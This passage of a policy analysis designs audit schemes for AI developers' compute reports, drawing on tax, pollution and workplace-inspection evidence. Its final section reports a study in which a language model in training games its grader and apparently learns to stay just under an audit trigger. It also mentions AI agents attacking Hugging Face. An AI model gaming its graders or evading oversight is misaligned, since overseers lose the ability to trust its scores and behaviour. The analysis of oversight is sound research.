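### Auditing the largest companies all the time

For decades the IRS assigned a permanent team to each of the largest US corporations and audited nearly every return they filed, under a scheme later called the Coordinated Industry Case program. IRS staff worked alongside the companies' tax departments, according to DeBacker and colleagues. This is the closest precedent for a compute regulator, which would also oversee a few very large companies. A company that is audited every year has no gap between audits to take advantage of.

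Companies that were almost certain to be audited could still avoid penalties. In the 1990s, the US General Accounting Office found that only about a quarter of the extra tax that examiners recommended for large corporations was finally assessed. Companies appealed, and the law was often unclear enough for them to win. This figure measures money rather than cases, but it suggests that a regulator with full access could still struggle to prove its findings. Disputes over compute reports should be easier to settle if the counting rules are precise.

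Since 2005 the IRS has also offered a voluntary program, the Compliance Assurance Process, in which large companies disclose major transactions during the year and try to settle any disputes before filing. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the IRS had not yet determined whether the program was meeting its goals. Companies that volunteer are probably more honest than average, so their good records would be weak evidence that the program works.

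Since 2004, the IRS has also required corporations with at least $10 million in assets to file a schedule explaining any differences between the profit in their accounts and the profit on their tax return (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, 2025). A company usually wants to show investors a high profit and the tax agency a low one. AI developers similarly have reasons to tell investors that they train on a huge scale. A regulator could ask them to reconcile those statements with their compute reports.

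Continuous audits have proved vulnerable to budget cuts. According to the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, the IRS audited more than nine in ten corporations with over $20 billion in assets in 2012, but fewer than four in ten in 2020. In 2019 the agency replaced the Coordinated Industry Case program with one that picks returns by their estimated risk. After Congress gave it more money in 2022, the IRS planned to raise the audit rate for corporations with more than $250 million in assets from 8.8% to 22.6%. Congress then took back most of the extra enforcement money. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that by March 2025 the agency had lost about 31% of its revenue agents, the staff who carry out audits.

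These cuts came even though audits of large taxpayers can recover enough tax to cover their cost. Compute audits would bring in only occasional fines, so a regulator would find its budget harder to defend. A fee on developers, like the one New York charges to run its new AI office, would give the regulator steadier funding.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

An AI developer has far more at stake than the firms in Uruguay, which paid an average of about $11,800 a year in tax. More than three-quarters of those firms had five employees or fewer. The example developer's gain of 400 million is about 34,000 times their average tax bill. A small-business owner who gets a letter from the tax agency may pay out of fear, while a large developer would ask its lawyers how often the regulator audits and how large its past penalties were. The calculation of p × F therefore probably describes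 the developer better than it describes a small firm, and the regulator should not count on the developer to overestimate p.

Fear may still affect the people inside the company. An engineer who has to sign a utilisation figure is in a position more like the small firm owner's, especially if a false signature could lead to prison. An audit reminder sent to that engineer could work better than the same letter sent to the company's legal department.

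A regulator also could not easily repeat these experiments. Kleven and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect a change of one or two percentage points. If there are only 20 developers, one company's decision changes the share of honest reports by five points. The regulator might also never learn which reports were false.

The Danish result on independent records is the most likely to carry over to compute reports, because it does not depend on how frightened or sophisticated the reporter is. A lawyer can advise a company on the odds of an audit, but can do little to help it pass off a false figure if the regulator already has the true one. However, some of the largest developers own their data centres, so until someone else measures their compute, they are more like self-employed Danes than employees.

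## Factory inspections in India and the United States: random against targeted

As long as only developers measure their training compute, a regulator has to send auditors to check it. The regulator can choose the auditors, and the companies they audit, at random or by judgement. Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat and a study of American workplaces suggest that it should choose auditors at random and most companies by risk, with a few companies chosen at random.

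### Auditors who could not choose their clients

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

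The safeguards achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

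- They assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges also repeated some of the readings at these plants near the end of the experiment. For particulates, such as soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit. The repeat readings put 41% within it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. A claim of 0.9 times a compute threshold is in the same range, and would comply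 without looking odd.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the experiment.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The estimate is 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the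 plants, so plants had reason to fear an honest report.

Assigning auditors at random removed their reason to please a plant, because the plant could no longer hire or dismiss them. But we can't tell from the experiment how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also depend on each other. Randomly assigned auditors could still take bribes if nobody repeated their readings, and repeating the readings wouldn't stop auditors from benefiting from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire.

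The new system did not make more plants submit audits. About 30% of plants in both groups filed nothing, and plants that fail to file usually claim to be exempt. A developer that falsely claims to be below a compute threshold avoids reporting in a similar way. A regulator that assigned auditors only to registered developers would get better reports from them but would still miss the example developer.

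### How a lenient auditor lowers the detection probability

The Gujarat figures suggest that auditors reported roughly 35% of true violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. Under the old system, 44% of the repeat readings were above the limit, and auditors had hidden violations equal to 29% of all readings. The estimate for the new system uses the same calculation.

Suppose auditors of training compute behaved the same way. The regulator has every report audited, but it learns of an error only if the auditor reports it, and it can prove 70% of the errors reported. The table shows the example developer's average gain from a false report when the penalty is 600 million and detection removes the gain, with losses shown as negative numbers.

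| Auditor | Share of errors reported | Detection probability if the auditor finds 60% of errors | Average gain (million) | Detection probability if the auditor finds 95% | Average gain (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 100% | 42% | −20 | 66.5% | −265 |
| New Gujarat system | 86% | 36% | 39 | 57% | −172 |
| Old Gujarat system | 35% | 15% | 253 | 23% | 167 |

Under the old system, filing a false report is worthwhile even if the auditor finds 95% of errors, which it could do by inspecting 280 chips. Better inspection technology would therefore help little when the auditor has a reason to keep quiet.

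AI auditors might behave better than the auditors in Gujarat because they have public reputations and would lose far more than a few hundred dollars in fees if they lost the work. But a developer that stands to gain $400 million can also offer an auditor much more than a small textile plant can.

### When extra inspections by lot did little

The same four researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, this time on inspections by the regulator's own staff. From a sample of 960 plants, they chose about half at random for extra inspections, with no input from the regulator. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, each of these plants was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That comes to about three visits a year, more than twice the usual number.

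Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. They think this is because the inspections went to the wrong plants. Randomly assigned inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator targeted itself.

To estimate the value of this discretion, the researchers modelled how the regulator chooses plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator has an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes, and it sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. Key numbers for the model came from the experiment, because the inspections it added were not targeted. The researchers then simulated assigning the same number of inspections by the regulator's judgement and at random.

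Inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. The regulator targeted plants so aggressively that half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Yet its information about the plants was poor, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

A hypothetical example shows how poor information can still be valuable. Suppose ten plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and an inspection prevents ten tonnes of pollution at one of those but one tonne anywhere else. A random inspection prevents 1.9 tonnes on average. If the regulator chooses plants by hunch and picks an extreme polluter only half the time, the average rises to 5.5 tonnes, almost three times as much.

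The threefold difference is less certain than the experiment's results because it comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator is trying to reduce pollution. Inspectors who avoided inspecting friends or took bribes would choose worse targets. Regulators may also prefer cases that are easy to win. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post on American inspections, gives the example of the IRS, which audits many low-income families because computers can easily show errors in their claims, even though there is little money to recover. A compute regulator under pressure to show results might similarly pursue small companies for clerical errors.

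### American workplaces: a lottery among the most dangerous

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and inspect less than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA combined targeted and random selection. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put about 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a main list and the next 7,000 on a reserve list. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on a list, so software drew a random subset.

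Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these draws as an experiment. Their sample covers 16,141 cases from 2001 to 2010 in which a draw decided whether OSHA would inspect a listed workplace. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep a worker away from work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

The true effect may be smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that the researchers' preplanned analysis found 4% fewer serious injuries over four years, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance. The foundation calls this estimate conservative because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had not been randomly selected, which reduces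 the measured difference between the two groups.

The researchers then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by making the same number of inspections but choosing workplaces differently. They used machine learning to predict each workplace's injuries if OSHA did not inspect it, and to estimate how much an inspection would reduce them. The inputs included the workplace's size, industry, injury history and past inspections. To avoid overstating how well the models performed, they trained them on half of the randomised cases and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits. The table compares the results, as quoted by Conversable Economist, with OSHA's actual program.

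| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual program |
|---|---|
| Lottery among those with high injury rates two years earlier | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 |

Simply counting past injuries would have achieved three-quarters of the extra benefit of the best targeting rule, and a regulator can explain that method. Four years of injuries more often point to a lasting problem than a single bad year, which can put a fairly safe workplace on OSHA's list. Johnson, Levine and Toffel accept in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that "black box" predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness, which a developer challenging an audit in court would probably raise too.

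A lottery can still be useful alongside targeting. OSHA's program was already targeted, since it drew only from workplaces with high injury rates. The researchers needed the lottery to learn where inspections worked because, as in the Danish tax experiment, random selection separates the effect of an inspection from the reasons someone was chosen for it.

### Did workplaces learn the rule?

A company that knows how a regulator picks its targets can try to avoid being picked. Johnson and colleagues looked for signs of this among workplaces with injury rates close to OSHA's cut-offs. Workplaces just above the main cut-off were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below it. If managers had been hiding injuries to stay off the list, unusually many workplaces should have reported rates just below the cut-off, but the researchers found no such cluster.

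In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' readings clustered just below the pollution limit. One likely reason is that Gujarat's limit was fixed and public. OSHA usually changed its cut-offs every year and applied them to injuries from two years earlier, so a manager filling in the survey could not know which number would be safe. A compute threshold is more like Gujarat's limit, because it is written into law and developers know it before they start training.

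OSHA also audited a random sample of survey responses against the workplaces' own injury logs. It could impose large fines for inaccurate responses, and it found little misreporting. Each year it added some workplaces to the inspection list because they had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates. But comparing a survey response with a log cannot reveal an injury that nobody logged, and comparing a developer's own compute estimates has the same weakness.

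*Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), an essay in The Regulatory Review by a University of Pennsylvania researcher, argues, however, that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that have high rates but follow the rules, and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. The firms that report inaccurately are the ones a compute regulator most needs to find. If it audited only the developers that reported the most compute, it would concentrate on those that had admitted to being above the threshold.

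Keeping the rule unpredictable can weaken deterrence, however. Uninspected workplaces just above a cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below it, so the higher risk of an inspection did not make them safer. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so the threat could not deter them. OSHA could accept this because its inspections prevented injuries directly. A compute audit comes after the training run and is useful mainly as a threat, so a regulator has to make sure that developers know they may face one, even if it does not reveal exactly how it chooses.

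### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

The three studies are consistent once random assignment of auditors is separated from random selection of sites. Assigning auditors at random works because their income no longer depends on satisfying the client. Random site selection wastes inspections when the regulator already has a good idea of where the problems are. Some random inspections are still worthwhile, because they test whether that idea is right and reach companies that have learned how to look harmless.

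A compute regulator does not yet have a good idea of which developers are likely to file false reports. OSHA could rank workplaces by four years of injuries, and Gujarat's inspectors already had a signal, however poor, of which plants were dirty. Compute reporting has no record of past violations, so a regulator could not train a model like the one that would have more than doubled the number of injuries OSHA prevented.

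The regulator can use other signs instead, such as a reported figure just below the threshold or a cluster large enough to have crossed it. The 2013 essay suggests two more, financial trouble and violations of other rules, as hypotheses about workplace safety. All these signs are guesses until audits test them, and a fair test must include developers who don't show the signs. If the regulator audits every developer in financial trouble and finds two false reports, it does not know whether financially healthy developers file false reports just as often.

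Random audits would answer that question slowly, because there are so few developers. In the earlier example, outside estimates raise an alarm about 12 of the 42 reports below the threshold. If one of the other 30 is also false, six random audits of those 30 have an 80% chance of missing it. A regulator with 42 reports might do better to audit almost all of them than to spend years learning which to skip.

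### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Most arrangements for auditing AI companies in 2026 resemble Gujarat's old system. Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, companies will hire and pay their own auditors. Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor can still hope that a lenient report will win next year's contract. In the EU, however, the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate a model on its behalf, so a provider cannot choose a lenient one.

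An investigation can also depend on the company for the models it uses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as those that took part in the attack, so it might have shared some of their blind spots.

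This is not evidence that METR softened its findings, and investigators may need a company's help to understand its systems. But an investigator that relies on free access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and an investigator without free access might have been unable to afford the work. Public money could solve this problem cheaply. For the example developer, $400,000 is 0.002% of annual turnover and 0.1% of what it gains from a false report. A fee like the one New York charges developers could pay for many such inquiries.

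In August 2026 California's legislature passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. According to Stan, the bill requires a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models. Certification can keep out unqualified auditors, and the threat of losing a certificate gives the others a reason to report accurately. But Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and each team needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology. They misreported anyway, because the plants were their customers and hardly anyone checked their work.

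Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose broader reforms. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A central fund like Gujarat's is one candidate.

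The proposal includes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. If the new body also repeated a random share of audits, it would play the same role as the engineering colleges in Gujarat. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits, but several of their recommendations would restrict what auditors can do.

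Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, which differ in how far the auditor has to trust the company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI companies in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. An audit at the second level might therefore catch a careless compute figure but miss a carefully falsified one. Auditors would have access to information about how a company divides its compute, but they would still depend partly on the company's own records.

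Gujarat's system would need changes to work for AI. It had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to make random assignment meaningful. If only five firms can audit a large training run and two of them have recently worked for the example developer, the regulator has three left to choose from, and the developer can try to win over all three in advance.

Rechecking 20% of audits would also be a weaker threat to AI auditors. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If the regulator rechecked a random 20% of plants, a team that falsified reports for all 15 would have a 96% chance of at least one recheck. An AI auditor with two clients would have a 36% chance. To raise that to 96%, the regulator would have to recheck about 80% of audits.

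## Designing audits for a handful of developers

Suppose a regulator oversees ten large developers, and five of them report training compute below the threshold. Four of the five are honest, and the fifth is the example developer. The regulator can carry out four full audits a year, and an audit of a false report has a 70% chance of finding the error and proving it. With so few companies, the detection probability depends heavily on how the regulator chooses which ones to audit.

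### Auditing only the reports that pay

If the regulator picks four of the ten developers at random, the example developer has a 40% chance of an audit, and the detection probability is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Under the EU's maximum fine, the break-even detection probability is 40% if detection removes the gain and 66.7% if it does not, so the false report is profitable in both cases.

On average, half of those audits go to developers that have reported being above the threshold. A developer escapes the law's duties by claiming to be below the threshold and gains nothing by falsely claiming to be above it. The regulator can therefore use a cut-off rule and draw all four audits from the five reports below the threshold. This raises the example developer's chance of an audit to 80% and the detection probability to 56%.

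Reinganum and Wilde (1985) reached the same rule for income tax in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*. They compared random audits with auditing only people who report an income below a cut-off, and found that random audits are never better and can be worse. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, a cut-off rule is the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends the idea to any number of possible reports. In its model, each report brings a payment, and the regulator sets an audit probability for each one. The value of lying is the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. Liars all choose the report where this value is highest, so the regulator should not audit reports that nobody would falsely submit. For a compute report below the threshold, the payment is the 400 million gain. If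 detection removes that gain, the penalty is 1 billion in total, and lying stops paying at an audit probability of 40%. Because the audits here miss 30% of false reports, the required audit probability rises to 57%.

The table shows what the example developer gains on average from a false report under four rules, with losses as negative numbers.

| Audit rule | Audits a year | Detection probability | Average gain if detection removes the gain (million) | Average gain if the developer keeps the gain (million) |
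|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all ten developers | 4 | 28% | 120 | 232 |
| Lottery among the five below the threshold | 4 | 56% | −160 | 64 |
| Every developer below the threshold | 5 | 70% | −300 | −20 |
| Lottery among the five, with audits that succeed 95% of the time | 4 | 76% | −360 | −56 |

With four audits, the cut-off rule deters the developer only if detection removes the gain. A fifth audit would be just enough to deter it whether or not detection removes the gain. Improving the audits would strengthen deterrence slightly more than adding a fifth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data protection audits. In its example, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, so any given fault has a 32% chance of being found. It recommends raising the 80% rate or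 choosing better which controls to check, instead of hiring more auditors.

Auditors can also re-examine earlier reports. If they did so every year, the random lottery's 28% chance of finding an error would rise to 63% after three years, provided that each audit had an independent chance of finding it. If an audit that missed the error because of the logs meant that later audits would miss it too, the chance would be 55%.

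A regulator could also make a low report less valuable. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies an official who distributes a good and can check only some of the claims. The best policy combines random audits of a targeted group with changes to what people receive. A compute regulator could apply this by placing some light duties on developers just below the threshold. If those duties cut the example developer's gain by 100 million, its break-even points would fall to 33% and 50%, and four audits under the cut-off rule would deter it in both cases.

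The cut-off rule misses developers that report a figure above the threshold but understate it to argue for an exemption. It also fails if the range of audited reports is too narrow. If the regulator audited only reports between 0.7 and 1.0 times the threshold, a developer that wanted to avoid an audit would report 0.6. And since developers below the threshold often file nothing, the regulator has to select audit targets at random from a list of companies with enough chips to cross it, rather than from the reports it receives.

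### When too many developers claim to be below

The 56% figure holds only while five developers report below the threshold. If three of the five that report above it joined the example developer in lying, there would be eight reports below the threshold. Four audits would then give each of these reports a 50% chance of being audited, and the detection probability would fall to 35%. Lying would be worthwhile for all four developers, as long as the other three had as much to gain as the example developer. If all five joined, the detection probability would fall to 28%, no better than under the random lottery.

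*Tax Riots* (Bassetto and Phelan, 2006) proves that a random audit scheme designed by standard methods can have an outcome in which households hide income because others do, since each household that lies makes lying safer for the rest. Likewise, the regulator could face ten honest developers for years and then, without changing anything, face several liars at once.

Das and colleagues design their rules for the worst case, in which agents settle on whichever stable pattern of behavior hurts the regulator most. By that standard, the regulator in the example must be able to audit six developers a year if detection removes the gain, and all ten if it does not. If it promised to audit every report below the threshold but only five developers filed one, it would carry out only five audits and keep the rest of the money in reserve.

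A laboratory experiment suggests that such collapses may be uncommon. In *Deterrence Effects of Auditing Rules*, Tan and Yim (2011) put students into groups of eight and randomly gave each a high or a low income. Those with a high income could save tax by reporting a low one. In some sessions, a computer audited each low report with a probability of 40%. In others, it audited two low reports chosen at random, so each lie lowered the risk of an audit for everyone else. Students with a high income lied 61% of the time under the first rule and 57% under the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The second rule needed fewer audits. Tan and Yim had chosen the numbers so that a purely selfish player would always lie. They then raised the share of high incomes so that universal lying and universal honesty were both stable, and the groups moved towards honesty.

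The students decided privately, and the computer reshuffled the groups every round. AI developers, however, are the same few companies every year, and they can see in New York's public list which competitors have registered. That makes it easier for them to copy each other's lying. Explicitly agreeing to lie would be riskier, because it would give each company evidence against the others.

### Why a bigger fine can lead to fewer audits

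If the cut-off rule works, all the reports below the threshold are true. The regulator then spends its whole audit budget on honest companies and finds no violations, year after year. It may be tempted to stop auditing, and developers that expect it to stop will lie.

Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game. The developer lies with probability x, and the regulator audits with probability a. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. G is the developer's gain, F the fine and d the chance that an audit finds and proves a false report. An audit costs the regulator c, and catching a false report is worth B to it. If detection removes the gain, then

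value of lying = G − a × d × (G + F)

value of auditing = x × d × B − c

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always audits, the developer is honest, and the audits are a waste. If the regulator therefore never audits, the developer lies, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. The only stable point is where each side is unpredictable enough to leave the other indifferent, so both values are zero:

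a = G / (d × (G + F))

x = c / (d × B)

Suppose an audit costs 5 million and catching a false report is worth 50 million to the regulator, both invented figures. At the EU's maximum fine, the regulator audits with a probability of 400 / (0.7 × 1,000), or 57%, and the developer lies with a probability of 5 / (0.7 × 50), or 14%. Doubling the fine to 1.2 billion lowers the audit rate to 36%, but the developer still lies 14% of the time because F does not appear in the formula for x.

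*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) drew this conclusion by treating crime as a game between criminals and the police. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for two AI models, a solver and an auditor that checks its answers. The solver's honesty depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's rewards. The paper adds that the models do not necessarily settle at the stable point. In practice, lying and auditing might rise and fall in turn.

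Even within the model, Tsebelis's result holds only for fines above about $171 million. Below that, the formula for a gives more than 100%, which means that even a guaranteed audit would not deter the developer. At California's $1 million fine, the example developer always lies. Raising the fine from $1 million to $600 million would therefore cut its lying rate from 100% to 14%, but once the fine is above $171 million, further increases would not change the rate.

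The value to the regulator of catching a false report, B, may also grow with the fine, since a record penalty earns the regulator credit and sometimes money. If doubling the fine also doubled B, the lying rate would halve to 7%. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with more detailed payoffs based on empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending after all.

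The most important assumption is that the regulator decides each time whether an audit is worth its cost. An agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to audit does not make this decision case by case.

### Binding the regulator in advance

Suppose instead that the law requires the regulator to audit three of the five reports below the threshold every year. Each report then has a 60% chance of being audited, and a false report has a 42% chance of being detected, just above the break-even point of 40%. The regulator audits about as often as it would in the inspection game, but the developer's rate of lying falls from 14% to zero because it can no longer hope that the regulator will give up auditing.

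Commitment also makes large fines useful again. If the maximum fine were 1.2 billion, two audits a year would be enough, because the 28% chance of detection would exceed the 25% break-even point. Das and colleagues prove that a regulator that commits to its audit rates can only benefit from a larger penalty or cheaper audits.

The regulator should still set the audit probability comfortably above the break-even point. In one of their small examples, everyone lies if the audit probability is below 25% and nobody lies if it is above. At exactly 25%, the regulator's payoff could be as low as 0.25, but just above 25% it is almost 1.9. A real regulator does not know the developer's gain precisely enough to set the probability just above the break-even point. If the gain were 500 million instead of 400 million, the break-even point would be 45%, and three audits would no longer be enough.

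Developers also have to know the audit rate the regulator has committed to. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game automated decisions, points out that people may underestimate a hidden audit rate. If the regulator audits 80% of low reports but developers think it audits 50%, they will act as if the chance of detection were 35% rather than 56%.

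A regulator could make its promise credible by drawing lots in public and publishing how many audits it completed each year, including those that found nothing. The audits also need secure funding. The US tax agency used to audit nearly all of the largest corporations, but it audited fewer as its budget shrank. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission decide whom to evaluate, which puts the Commission closer to the inspection game. Illinois will have a binding audit schedule from 2028, although companies there will choose their own auditors.

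### More audits for developers with a record

A regulator that cannot audit everyone could concentrate on developers it has already caught. The economist Winston Harrington proposed such a rule in 1988, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) sets it out formally. The regulator divides companies into a normal group and a target group, which faces more frequent inspections and larger fines. A company found in violation enters the target group and leaves only after a clean inspection.

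Suppose the regulator audits 40% of normal developers and 80% of those in the target group each year, chosen at random, so that the detection probabilities are 28% and 56%. The fine is 600 million in both groups. The example developer could gain 400 million from a false report every year, and it keeps the gain even when caught. In the target group, its expected fine is 336 million, so lying would still be profitable if it considered only one year. But an honest report gives it a better chance of returning to the normal group, where lying brings in an average of 232 million a year after fines. That prospect adds about 152 million to the incentive to be honest, according to Friesen's formula with a 10% annual discount rate. Together with the expected fine, this makes 488 million, which is more than the gain, so the developer reports truthfully.

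In this example, the company reports truthfully only while it is in the target group, about a quarter of the time, and starts lying again once it leaves. Friesen shows that the rule has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because a stricter regime is no threat to a company that always complies. The rule helps a regulator with a small budget, but it does not prevent a first false report, and even one may matter a great deal if it concerns a powerful model.

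Evidence from pollution control suggests that tougher treatment of repeat offenders can still be very valuable. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) modelled the US Environmental Protection Agency's treatment of repeat offenders, who face high fines and are designated high-priority violators. It estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher at the same level of fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to hold damage constant. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's rule in a laboratory and found that people's compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

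A developer may train only one or two models a year near a threshold, so a compute regulator would collect records more slowly than a regulator of polluting plants, which can break the rules every day. None of the AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois sets a higher audit rate for a developer caught in a false report. New York and Illinois do apply part of Harrington's rule by tripling the maximum fine for a repeat violation, but the resulting $3 million is still less than 1% of the example developer's gain.

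### A lower fine for developers that correct themselves

A developer that regrets a false report has little reason to admit it if confessing brings the same fine as being caught. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) proposes charging people who come forward a sanction equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. Violators then prefer to confess, but breaking the rule is no more attractive, because the expected penalty for doing so stays about the same. The regulator also saves the cost of auditing those who confess.

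For the example developer under the cut-off rule, the expected fine is 56% of 600 million, or 336 million. If it can keep its gain after confessing, any reduced fine below 336 million should persuade it to correct its figure. If it must also give up its 400 million gain, staying silent costs 56% of 1 billion, or 560 million on average, and confessing costs 400 million plus the reduced fine. The reduced fine must therefore be below 160 million, a discount of at least 73% from the full 600 million.

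Discounts on the fine for confessing do not work without a serious risk of detection. Under the random lottery, the developer loses 280 million on average by staying silent. If it confessed, it would lose the 400 million even if the regulator waived the whole fine, so it would not confess.

Too large a discount creates a different problem. Suppose a developer could file a false report, release its model three months early, correct the figure without any fine and keep 100 million in extra profit. Every developer would then have a reason to lie for three months. The reduced fine has to be larger than the extra profit the developer keeps. The offer should also end before the regulator draws lots for audits. A developer that knows it will be audited faces a 70% chance of detection, so it would gladly confess in return for a reduced fine based on a 56% chance.

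Confessions would also strengthen the cut-off rule. If one of the five developers withdrew a false report, the regulator could audit all four others, and the detection probability for each would rise from 56% to 70%.

None of the four AI laws gives a fixed discount for correcting a false figure. In the Commission's merger cases, GE got no credit for correcting its notification within weeks, although Facebook got some for cooperating later. US criminal law is more generous. When Kaplow and Shavell were writing, the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations were about to introduce large reductions for companies that report their own offences. Those guidelines would apply to a developer convicted of lying to an agency.

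### An experiment on language models in training

No regulator has tested audit rules on AI developers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several on AI models, treating a language model in training as a company and a second model, which grades its answers, as the regulator. Developers often train language models to earn high scores from such a grader. The model being trained learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses, for instance by inventing confident details, so its score rises faster than the quality of its answers.

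In an audit, a better pair of graders replaced the normal score with their own and fined the model if the normal score was much higher. The researchers paired audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fines of 50, 20 and 5 units, so the audit rate times the fine was always 1. In Becker's theory, all three pairs should deter equally well. Two other AI models then judged how often the trained model's answers were better than before this training.

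| Audits during training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Targeted at suspicious answers | 73.1% |

Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share by about 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 6.5. Rare audits with large fines halved the part of the score gain that did not reflect better quality, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers.

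The targeted audits checked an answer whenever two graders disagreed about it by more than a set amount. They had the best result, but they also checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Per audit, they were about as effective as random ones. A small cluster of answers fell just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit, which suggests that the model was learning to stay under it. The cluster was 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, but the margin of error includes zero.

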